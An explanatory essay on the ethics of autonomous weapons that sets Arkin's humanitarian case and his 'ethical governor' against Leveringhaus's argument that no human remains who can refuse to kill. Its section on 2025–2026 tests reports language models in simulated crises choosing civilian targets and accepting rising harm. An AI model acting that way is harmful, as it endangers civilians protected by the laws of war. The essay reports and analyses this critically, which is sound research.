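# Alex Leveringhaus and Ronald Arkin on whether robots could fight more ethically than soldiers

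## Who Leveringhaus and Arkin are, and what they disagree about

An autonomous weapon is one that, once programmed, can find and attack targets without further human direction. For about twenty years, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether armies should use such weapons. Much of the argument concerns the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which govern conduct in armed conflict. Soldiers sometimes break these laws, and civilians die as a result. If robots broke them less often, would anything still be wrong with sending robots to kill?

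The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks a robot that fought more ethically than soldiers would be a humanitarian gain. He and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, partly funded by the US Army, worked on software to keep an armed robot's use of force within the laws of war. He described this work in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A year later he turned the book into an article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, in which he argued that robots could in time behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, because they don't need to protect themselves and don't get angry.

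Alex Leveringhaus is a political philosopher who writes on the ethics of armed conflict and began studying autonomous weapons as a researcher at Oxford. In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he named Arkin as one of the main advocates of these weapons and argued against fully autonomous ones. He objects that they leave nobody at the point of killing who can still decide not to kill.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

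Arkin and Leveringhaus mean nearly the same thing by "autonomous". In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin used the word in a roboticist's sense, to mean able to designate and engage a target without additional human intervention once someone has assigned the task. He set aside the philosopher's sense, which involves free will and moral agency. Leveringhaus also used the technological sense in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). He noted that autonomous weapons are the opposite of autonomous in the moral sense, because they do not act for reasons of their own.

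Leveringhaus sorts weapons by how much the operator still does, using a scheme borrowed from the US military. The operator of an in-the-loop system, such as a remote-controlled drone, makes all the decisions. The operator of an on-the-loop system programs the machine and lets it run, but stays on stand-by and can override it. An out-of-the-loop system runs with nobody on stand-by. In the 2016 book Leveringhaus counted both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems as autonomous. By 2022 he was using the term for out-of-the-loop systems, which are also the main target of his moral objection.

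Leveringhaus gives the example of a weapon programmed to search for and destroy enemy tanks. If an operator watched a video feed and picked out each tank, the weapon would be in the loop. Without an operator after launch, it would be out of the loop, though its programming would still let it attack only things in the category "enemy tank". The programmer cannot easily predict which tank it will attack, or where or when. Leveringhaus uses this unpredictability to distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones, which respond less flexibly to their surroundings, though he admits that the boundary is fluid.

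Such weapons are old if they are defined broadly. In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus (2013) pointed out that a landmine needs no operator either. He suggested that the newer weapons differ in being "cognitive systems", which take in information through sensors, analyse it, decide how to proceed and carry out the decision. He wrote that missile defences of the time were usually autonomous in sensing and acting, while people were still involved in the analysis and the decision.

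The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that militaries today use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and under a human supervisor who can intervene. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in conflict zones a few times, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those talks, held in Geneva, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Some 100 states support binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

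### Whom soldiers may kill

Arkin proposes to judge robots by how well they follow the laws of war, so his standard depends on what those laws forbid and what they leave open.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. This is hard because a person's status can change quickly and may depend on a gesture. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain it when they are wounded, sick or surrendering (*hors de combat*, or out of the fight). Recognising a human figure, even one in uniform, is therefore only a small part of what a machine must do to follow the rule.

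The proportionality rule covers harm to civilians that an attacker foresees but does not intend. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Leveringhaus illustrates the moral version of the rule with two imaginary bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, which is never permissible. Tom bombs a munitions factory and kills people nearby. His attack may be permissible if the deaths are not excessive and he took due care, because he could have destroyed the factory just as well if the neighbourhood had been empty.

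Neither rule protects an ordinary enemy soldier, which people used to thinking about self-defence or policing tend to miss. Police officers may use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life. In war, as Leveringhaus and Giacca explained in their 2014 policy paper *Robo-Wars*, international humanitarian law does not prohibit killing legitimate targets so long as the attacker respects its other rules. A combatant is a legitimate target because of his status, whatever he is doing. The enemy may therefore lawfully shoot a soldier who is asleep in his tent and threatens nobody, provided he has not surrendered and is not wounded.

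Leveringhaus accepts the same position in morality. He follows Michael Walzer, the American theorist whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) set the terms for most later work on *jus in bello*, the moral rules for conduct in war. On this view, combatants are the human instruments of their state and have no moral claim against the other side not to be killed. Leveringhaus says that many die simply for being in the wrong place at the wrong time. Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, reject Walzer's account of whom soldiers may kill. Leveringhaus keeps it largely for convenience, and thinks that many of the same problems would arise under the rival theories.

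Suppose a robot shoots the sleeping soldier. He is a lawful target, no civilian is harmed, and neither the robot nor the people who sent it have broken a rule. Anyone who judges robots only by their violations will find no fault with the killing. Yet a human soldier in the robot's place might have let the man sleep, which the rules also allow. Leveringhaus's mature objection is about killings like this, which the rules permit but don't require.

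### Whose decision the killing is

He came to that objection later. In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "killer robots", and in April 2013 the UN's expert on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, recommended a moratorium. Leveringhaus responded sceptically to the alarm in a June 2013 essay, accusing the critics of three fallacies: believing that armies would use these weapons for every task, that the weapons would make war riskless, and that there is something perverse in letting machines make life-and-death decisions.

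Leveringhaus gives two reasons for rejecting the complaint about life and death. One is that the complaint treats the robot as a moral agent. He grants that a robot is an agent in a thin sense, since it interacts with its environment and adjusts its behaviour. But a moral agent must also be something toward which people can justifiably hold what the philosopher Peter Strawson called "reactive attitudes", such as praise and blame, and nobody is justified in blaming a device that people have engineered for a task. He therefore argues that the useful question is whether people may use a robot to destroy a given target, not whether robots should have moral permission to kill.

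His other reason is that soldiers in an army do not choose their own targets. Their superiors choose for them, and a robot would likewise attack what its programmers had told it to attack. An army that let its machines decide whom to fight would abolish itself as an institution.

One objection is that the programmer chooses only a category of target, and something still has to choose the particular victim. Leveringhaus addressed this in 2022 by separating two levels of choice. A programmer, whom he calls Tam, makes the large decision to attack enemy combatants. The machine then makes a "micro-choice" to hit one combatant in that category rather than another. Leveringhaus concedes that it may be impossible to find out why the machine hit that one. But he compares the case to an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell kills whoever is there, or nobody,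 and no one ever learns why it killed one man and not his neighbour. If the arbitrariness of the mortar strike does not wrong its victim, Leveringhaus sees no reason to think that the arbitrariness of the robot's strike does.

The comparison counts against the idea that a machine has taken over a human decision, but it gives less support to the idea that the human decision was a good one. The ICRC agrees with Leveringhaus that a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Since users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific target, and probably will not know it, the ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. It doubts that anyone can do this for weapons aimed at people, and it wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons.

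In 2013 Leveringhaus opposed banning autonomous weapons as a class. He agreed with critics that machines could hardly tell combatants from non-combatants, but replied that many of the systems under development were meant to attack objects with a fairly unambiguous "signature", not people. He cited Taranis, a British stealth aircraft that he said finds radar stations by their emissions and destroys them. This was an overstatement, and a year later he and Giacca described Taranis as an unarmed test aircraft that could not select its own targets. He argued that whether an army could lawfully use such a weapon would depend on the task and the setting, so a blanket ban was "at first sight" unjustified. He added that even the staunchest defenders of these weapons did not claim they would suit every task, and in a note to that sentence he thanked Ron Arkin for discussions.

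The two had similar views on policy that year. Arkin also called a ban premature and held that the machines lack moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He was slightly more cautious, since he supported the moratorium, which Leveringhaus's essay only mentioned.

### How the exchange ran

The 2013 essay likens the robot to a soldier because both act under orders. In later work, Leveringhaus gradually came to base his objection on a difference between them, which is that a soldier can refuse. In 2014 he and Giacca still recommended regulation case by case, but they also asked manufacturers and militaries to ensure that an operator could override a robot at any stage of its deployment. He set out the full objection, which he calls the argument from human agency, in the 2016 book. In *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), a post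 for the Red Cross (ICRC) law and policy blog, he restated its central idea that a decision to kill is so grave that there should be a chance to reconsider it, even when the target is lawful. In the 2022 chapter he kept the argument but allowed that large humanitarian gains could outweigh what is lost when a machine replaces a soldier, and he put the burden of proof on those who promise such gains.

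Arkin made his main statements before nearly all of this, and he does not appear to have answered Leveringhaus in print. Leveringhaus discusses Arkin by name in the book and cites the 2010 article in the chapter as the source of the humanitarian argument, the claim that autonomous weapons would keep the laws of war more strictly than soldiers and so reduce suffering. The objections that Arkin listed in 2013 include responsibility for war crimes, an easier path into war, and the military's possible reluctance to give robots a right to refuse orders. The last of these touches on Leveringhaus's theme, but Arkin was writing three years before the book. Arkin is also less enthusiastic about autonomous weapons than his role in Leveringhaus's work might suggest. In a later printed debate over a ban, he wrote that he was not "pro" lethal autonomous weapons and that he found the present toll of civilian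 casualties unacceptable.

Arkin and Leveringhaus disagree about what machines will be able to do. Arkin wrote in 2013 that he saw no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that outperform humans in moral behaviour, though he expected them "not soon and not easily". Leveringhaus wrote in 2022 that it was hard to see how a machine could ever make the qualitative judgement that someone is a combatant. Neither offers much of an argument here, since Arkin relies on the lack of a known obstacle and Leveringhaus says only that he finds a solution hard to imagine.

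Leveringhaus grants Arkin, for the sake of argument, an idealised weapon that can tell legitimate from illegitimate targets, and asks whether programming it to kill people would still be objectionable. Arkin's test for such a weapon is whether it follows the laws of war better than human soldiers do, without performing the mission worse. If it passes, he thinks there may even be a moral imperative to use it. Leveringhaus wants the improvement to be large enough to make up for the loss of a human who could have chosen not to kill. A robot that followed the laws of war only slightly better than the soldiers it replaced would therefore pass Arkin's test but could well fail Leveringhaus's.

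## The case that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

In his 2010 article, Arkin argued that soldiers often break the laws of war for reasons that need not apply to robots, so a robot could obey those laws better than soldiers do even if it sometimes broke them.

### Six reasons for optimism

Three of Arkin's six reasons concern human weaknesses that a robot would lack. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed risks his life by waiting to find out. A robot could wait or move closer, because its commander can accept losing it. It would also feel no fear, anger or frustration. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and overlook whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Scenario fulfillment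 may have contributed to that error.

The other three reasons are things a robot might do better than a person. Engineers could give it sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls and detectors for ground vibration. It could combine information from many sources faster than a person could before firing. A robot working alongside soldiers could also watch their conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might make them behave better.

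Some of these advantages do not depend on letting the robot decide when to fire. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger, so remote control already removes the need to shoot in self-defence. Better sensors can inform a human operator, and an unarmed robot can report a war crime. The advantages specific to autonomy are speed and the absence of emotion and stress at the moment of decision. But a machine that avoids human mistakes may make others, such as misreading a scene its designers did not foresee.

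### How soldiers behave

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of troops thought all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say yes. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

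Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. The survey partly supports this. People have reason to hide misconduct, so the true rate of mistreatment may have been higher than 10%. The link between anger and mistreatment also fits his claim that emotion is part of the problem, although troops who saw heavy combat were also more likely to mistreat civilians, and the two causes are hard to separate. The survey shows room for improvement, but it included no machines and did not measure how often troops killed unlawfully, so it gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's.

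The survey also covers a different kind of war from the one Arkin has in mind. The troops in Iraq were fighting insurgents among civilians, and Arkin wrote in 2013 that ethical robots were not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency. He was thinking of wars between states, and of narrow situations in which a machine could manage with a limited set of moral rules, which he calls "bounded morality".

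Not all misconduct begins with the soldier. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, as well as revenge and inexperience. His list of motives for killing civilians includes genocide and the wish to punish a population into compliance. He says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but the people who give a robot its mission may still think this way. He also cites, as a human failing, the army historian S. L. A. Marshall's finding that most of the American soldiers he studied in the Second World War did not fire at the enemy.

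### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Arkin's group at Georgia Tech wrote prototype software to keep a robot's use of force within the rules. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the software that plans the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the planner proposes an attack, the governor can let it through, change it or block it. The check has five steps:

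1. The robot's recognition software classifies each possible target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply on every mission, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire on a particular mission. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.
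4. It looks for an order that positively requires the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire.
5. It searches for a proportionate way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected harm. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.

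The governor considers proportionality only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then uses a table to decide how much collateral damage to allow, based on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The robot may not cause any collateral damage at level 1, but it may cause low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration.

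They tested the governor only in simulation, on an uncrewed aircraft whose planner would attack any enemy it had identified. In one scenario the aircraft found enemy troops attending a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point where the aircraft could release a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

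These demonstrations show that the software can apply written rules to facts it already has, but not that a robot could establish those facts. The governor's program includes a rule that if an enemy surrenders or is wounded, the robot must hold its fire and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner. But something must first recognise the surrender or wound. The researchers called accurate recognition of targets a major assumption of their work, and Arkin listed it in 2010 among the "daunting problems" that remained.

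Arkin has never presented the governor as ready for use. He called it "very preliminary" in 2010, and in 2013 he described the work as "baby-steps" and acknowledged that there might be far better approaches. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2017), he wrote that ethical autonomy was still at a very early stage of basic research and that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. He also explained that ethical rules are hard to program because they are abstract, open to interpretation and sometimes in conflict. As an example of a later use for the governor, he described a small health-care robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver start to go wrong. In the 2013 essay in which he backed a moratorium, Arkin wrote that he would not oppose removing autonomous weapons from the battlefield altogether if international society saw fit.

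### How reliable a robot must be

Arkin's test is only whether a robot would do better than soldiers. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend these weapons but think a lower death toll is not enough, because the people who bear the remaining risk may have a fair complaint.

They explain this with imaginary policies. Suppose that each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000, which would be unfair to them. Another policy would remove the risk for ten million people and halve it for the rest. About 10 people would then die, and nobody would be worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that using robots can be fair in this second way, since one side's soldiers would escape danger while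 the other side's civilians would face less of it.

For this to hold, civilians must be safer. Simpson and Müller require that a force that includes robots pose a lower risk of unjust death to a civilian than an all-human force does, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. A robot slightly better than a soldier would therefore pass Arkin's test but fail theirs if engineers could have made it safer.

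Simpson and Müller do not require robots to be perfect. Engineers build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system must achieve. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think that some mistaken killings by a properly built robot could likewise be nobody's fault. They want governments to set the tolerance level, test the robots and license them.

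Simpson and Müller admit that whether r2 would be less than r1 is a deep and difficult question. They claim only that some robots could meet the condition, most obviously where civilians rarely go, such as underwater, in space or in air-to-air combat. They also imagine robots that use heat and shape to find armoured vehicles crossing into eastern Ukraine, or that attack pick-up trucks with mounted guns in areas where Islamic State operates. The pick-up example is less convincing because they expect some fighters to use human shields, and the robot would then have to judge proportionality as well as recognise a truck.

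Whether the condition is met also depends on how often armies fight. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each operation but armies launched three times as many operations, civilians would be in more danger than before. Simpson and Müller accept that robots might make war too easy to start, but they treat this as a separate objection.

Erich Riesen sets a lower standard, because many of the benefits he considers go to soldiers. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he builds on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's argument for drones, which holds that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to a needless risk of death. Riesen adds psychological harm and "moral risk", the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing. A drone crew in Nevada can still suffer trauma or guilt, even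 though it is safe from enemy fire. He thinks an autonomous weapon need only follow the laws of war as well as the average drone or other human-controlled system, since soldiers would then benefit even if civilians were no safer.

Riesen's argument about guilt is open to doubt. He compares guilt to pain, and says it is better for a hundred people to suffer a little than for one person to suffer a hundred times as much. He would therefore rather spread the blame for a mistaken killing among designers, testers and regulators than leave it with one young soldier. But people with a small share of the blame may take less care. Riesen grants that this could happen with drone pilots, but replies that shared blame cannot change how a machine behaves. Shared blame could still change how carefully people design and test the machine.

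Riesen also argues that robots would benefit enemy soldiers and civilians. Armies often use lethal force because gentler methods would endanger their own troops, and a robot could take that risk instead. He concedes that this argument applies equally to remote-controlled machines. He concludes that research should continue, but does not claim that armies should use the weapons whatever the objections.

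### Leveringhaus's doubts

Leveringhaus thinks nobody has yet shown that robots could obey the laws of war this well. In 2014 Leveringhaus and Giacca accepted that robots should be held to the standard of imperfect human decisions, not perfect ones. But they put the burden of proof on those who say machines can meet that standard. How would a robot tell a child with a toy gun from a soldier with a machine gun, or a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded man?

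Leveringhaus and Giacca found proportionality just as hard to program. A programmer would have to decide, for example, whether a civilian life counts as 1.5 units and the destruction of an enemy tank as two, and what to do if gains on another front make the tank less important. The ethical governor's table offers one way to assign units, but its values were invented, and somebody would have to keep changing the targets' ratings as the war went on. Leveringhaus and Giacca also considered having an officer make the judgement before launch and program the robot with the result, so that it would work like a very sophisticated guided missile. But they argued that a human would still have to supervise it because circumstances keep changing after launch.

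They concluded that the scope for lawful use was very limited. It might include remote places such as deserts and the high seas, and fighting between machines. Simpson and Müller's most confident examples a year later were much the same. This is a problem for the humanitarian argument, because robots are most likely to obey the laws of war where there are few civilians to save. The misconduct in the Surgeon General's survey took place among civilians, where the enemy is hardest to identify and where Arkin did not expect to use robots soon.

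By 2022 Leveringhaus was calling the deployment of autonomous weapons reckless, with few exceptions. He included even weapons aimed at objects, because an autonomous tank might run over a civilian on the way to its target, and an autonomous submarine might mistake a refugee boat for an enemy vessel. He gave three answers to the objection that soldiers are unpredictable too. Robots cannot take over everything soldiers do, so human error and wrongdoing will remain. Robots are also unlikely to perform any better than soldiers with present technology. Finally, a fully armed weapons system can do far more damage than any single soldier.

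The point about replacing soldiers is weaker than it looks, because Arkin proposes that robots work alongside soldiers, not replace them all. If robots committed fewer violations than soldiers in some tasks, total violations would fall even if soldiers kept making mistakes in others. The point about damage depends on whom the robot replaces. An autonomous bomber can do more harm than a rifleman, but so can a bomber with a human crew. Leveringhaus would have a stronger case if he compared errors instead of firepower, since one software fault could affect every robot running the same program.

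Arkin largely agrees with him about present performance. Whether deployment is reckless then depends on how well an army knows its weapon's failure rate. Simpson and Müller use the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Regulators cannot predict which patients will be affected, but they can approve the drug if they know that few will be. Similarly, an army might responsibly use a weapon whose individual choices it could not predict, so long as it knew that mistakes were rare. But a weapon's failure rate is harder to establish than a drug's, because an enemy will try to make the weapon fail. The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

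### Tests of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Riesen says in the Blog of the APA post that philosophers cannot settle by reasoning alone whether machines can reliably apply judgements that people have made in advance. In October 2025, the ICRC gave reasons for pessimism, at least where the targets are people. To a machine's sensors, a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands might look much like one preparing to fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his legal protection if he acts for personal gain, but temporarily loses it if he is helping the enemy. The ICRC says that such judgements cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile. Its argument is based on law rather than tests, and applies most clearly to weapons that match sensor readings to a fixed pattern. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can at least take a description of the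 context into account.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models handle the laws of war. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted for the countries involved over many turns. All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, and the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models had no dead comrades to avenge, so this is some evidence that removing human anger does not by itself produce restraint.

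Newer models did fairly well on a different test. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, including dilemmas about human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Two legal experts annotated each scenario, and the researchers measured how often a model's recommendation was lawful when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0% and GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, scored 31.0%.

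The low score matters because a weapon that loses contact with its base has to rely on the computer it carries, which may have room for only a small model. Li and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when they compressed models to save memory or withheld information about the battlefield. Making the models reason explicitly reduced violations. The researchers concluded that current models were not ready for autonomous use in high-stakes combat.

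The best scores count against Leveringhaus and Giacca's suspicion that machines could not make such judgements at all. But the models worked from written scenarios and did not have to recognise a wounded soldier through a camera, so the ethical governor's largest assumption remains untested. It is also unclear whether 92% is good by human standards, because Drinkall and Li and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with officers facing the same decisions.

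## Leveringhaus's answer: what is lost when no human can refuse to kill

Even if engineers solved all these problems, so that a robot attacked only lawful targets and never caused excessive civilian harm, Leveringhaus thinks an army would lose something by sending it in place of a soldier. His argument from human agency starts from the fact that a soldier can decide not to shoot. This objection is separate from his complaint that deploying such weapons today is reckless.

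### The argument step by step

Leveringhaus restated the argument in 2022. With a premise from his 2017 essay on distance (step 6), it runs as follows:

1. The robot complies fully with the laws of war, as Leveringhaus grants for the sake of argument.
2. Law and morality permit soldiers to kill an enemy combatant but rarely require it, and it may be better to let him live.
3. Soldiers sometimes do let him live, even under orders to fire.
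4. An out-of-the-loop weapon will not. Once it has made its micro-choice of a target, it carries out its programming.
5. No operator is standing by, so after launch nobody can revise the decision to kill.
6. Killing a person is so grave that someone should have the chance to reconsider it, even when the target is lawful.

Leveringhaus concludes that something of value is lost when an army replaces human agency with artificial agency. Artificial agency here means a machine's capacity to sense and act on its surroundings as it carries out its programming, without being morally responsible for what it does.

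The second step is compatible with the fact that commanders order soldiers to shoot and may punish those who refuse, because the duty to obey comes from military discipline. No rule of international humanitarian law obliges an army to kill every lawful target it finds. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) build a legal argument on this point in *Programmed to Obey*. They fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows, whereas human armies have always used it selectively.

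In a short 2014 passage headed "Who pulls the trigger?", Leveringhaus and Giacca acknowledged that some soldiers have killed great numbers of people and committed war crimes, but noted that mercy, pity, compassion or "sheer abhorrence" stopped others from firing at the enemy. They tentatively suggested that if anyone has to pull a trigger, a human should pull it or refuse to. Leveringhaus was more definite in *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016). In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he wrote that the enemy is a fellow human being with one life to live, and that robots cannot put down their guns because they "pity the poor sod" in front of them.

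A year later, in his post for the ICRC blog, he explained the loss in terms of distance. A drone operator may sit thousands of miles from the battlefield but sees the target and the aftermath, while someone who programs an autonomous weapon sees neither. A long chain of causes, and perhaps a long time, separates the programmer from the killing, which makes it difficult to have second thoughts. Leveringhaus still thinks it can be wrong not to shoot, for example when a hostage taker is threatening a small child.

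The same post mentions Walzer's "naked soldiers", enemies who are defenceless and pose no threat for the moment. Walzer takes one case, which Shany and Shereshevsky retell, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell did not fire at a half-dressed man who was running along the top of an enemy trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also wrote that a man in that state is visibly a fellow creature, not a "Fascist". Walzer says the rules of war do not forbid killing such a man. Leveringhaus thinks soldiers have nonetheless developed informal norms against it, because they know what it is to be vulnerable, and he wonders whether those norms can survive when one side fights from far away.

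Leveringhaus thinks that even if the man with the trousers had no right to be spared, it matters whether anyone could have spared him. Rights are not the whole of morality, he argues, and killing someone can be permissible and still undesirable. He thinks this is especially true in war, where combatants often die without having done anything. That seems right about Orwell's man, but it is less clear about an enemy who will be shooting at Orwell's comrades the next morning, since sparing him may lead to other deaths.

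### When better compliance means more deaths

Robots could follow the rules more strictly than soldiers and still kill more people, as an invented example shows. Defenders of the humanitarian argument expect stricter compliance to reduce deaths.

Soldiers meet 100 enemy combatants, all lawful targets. The soldiers kill 90, spare ten, and unlawfully kill five civilians. Robots on the same mission kill all 100 combatants and one civilian. The last row shows what happens if the soldiers behave much worse towards civilians.

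| Force | Combatants killed | Civilians unlawfully killed | Total dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Robots | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Less disciplined soldiers | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The robots kill one civilian where the ordinary soldiers kill five, so they pass Arkin's test, but six more people die in total. Compared with the less disciplined soldiers, the robots save 19 lives overall. Robots reduce total deaths only if the civilians they save outnumber the combatants whom soldiers would have spared. With these figures, both forces kill the same number of people when the soldiers kill 11 civilians.

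Counting every death equally is disputable, because civilians, unlike combatants, have a claim not to be attacked. Suppose one civilian death is as bad as *w* combatant deaths. The ordinary soldiers then cause a loss of 90 + 5*w*, and the robots a loss of 100 + *w*, so the robots do better whenever *w* is greater than 2.5. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is three times as bad as killing an enemy soldier should prefer the robots, even though they kill more people. The example also leaves out what the ten spared men do next. Some might surrender, while others might go back to fighting and kill someone.

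### Marshall's soldiers who did not fire

The best-known figure that seems relevant to how often soldiers spare lawful targets comes from the army historian S. L. A. Marshall. According to Arkin, interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War showed that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% could have. That would mean about 260 of the 400 could have fired and did not. Arkin also cites a study which found that half of the F-86 fighter pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns.

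Arkin counts soldiers' reluctance to fire as a human failing and concludes, among other things, that they lacked an "offensive spirit". Leveringhaus also notes that soldiers have often not engaged the enemy when ordered to, but he treats this as evidence of something worth protecting. Each view fits some cases, because a soldier who holds his fire may spare a man who threatens nobody or may leave his comrades to die. But if most soldiers really held their fire, robots that always fired could kill far more people than soldiers do without breaking any rules.

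But Marshall's figure is unreliable. American Heritage, a history magazine, reported that his claim made him famous and that one veteran thought he was a liar. The papers Marshall left at his death in 1977 contain no statistical analysis supporting the figure and hardly any of his interview notebooks. The historian Roger Spiller, quoted by the History News Network, said that historians had accepted the ratio out of "intellectual sloth", because it was an easy answer. A writer for HistoryNet called the 15% figure a fiction. Marshall also has defenders. A historian who had worked with him wrote in American Heritage that the statistics were Marshall's own, but that he also believed a large percentage of American soldiers were not aggressive.

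Even an accurate figure would not measure mercy, since a soldier may also hold his fire because he is terrified, cannot see a target or does not want to give away his position. Leveringhaus does not rely on Marshall in the 2022 chapter, and his argument requires only that some soldiers hold back for humane reasons, as Orwell did. But the argument is weaker if soldiers rarely spare anyone, because replacing them with robots would then lead to few additional deaths.

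### Could a robot show mercy?

Hunter Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, rejects the assumption that a robot must attack every lawful target it meets. Building on Arkin's ethical governor, he proposes a robot that first tries to evade or subdue an enemy and uses lethal force only when its rules oblige it to. In his example, a robot on patrol with American infantry must use proportionate force if a member of the squad is about to be captured. Programmers could also add a general rule against killing enemy soldiers who pose no direct threat to the robot or to soldiers nearby, though Cantrell grants that this rule would not be simple to write.

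This is a good reply if the worry is about how many people die. In the invented example, robots that spared ten combatants would leave 91 people dead, compared with 95 for the soldiers. The robots might also be more consistent than soldiers. Cantrell points out that humans do not have a good record of mercy in war, and that propaganda often makes the enemy seem less than human.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) complains more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Shany and Shereshevsky quote his warning that anyone who counts soldiers' compassion in their favour must also count the times it fails and a soldier deliberately kills a civilian. It is hard to leave soldiers free to disobey an order to shoot without also leaving them free to shoot when no order permits it.

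On Leveringhaus's account, a robot that followed Cantrell's rule would not be merciful, because it would be carrying out its programming whether it spared someone or killed him. The programmer might have been merciful, but only in advance and towards a whole class of people he would never see. He could write a rule for men who are asleep or bathing, but he would probably not think of a man holding up his trousers. An enemy who knew the rule could also easily exploit it by looking harmless until the robot had passed.

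Shany and Shereshevsky accept that machines which imitated human restraint would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build any. They add that such restraint would still be scripted. They value choice itself, including a soldier's inexplicable change of heart or even a whim, because it allows both soldier and target to believe that the outcome is still open.

This is harder to defend than Leveringhaus's appeal to pity. Engineers could give a robot's targets some reason to hope by building it to spare one in ten at random. If that seems a poor substitute for Orwell's decision, the reason is surely that nobody has recognised the target as a fellow human being, since the outcome is open in both cases.

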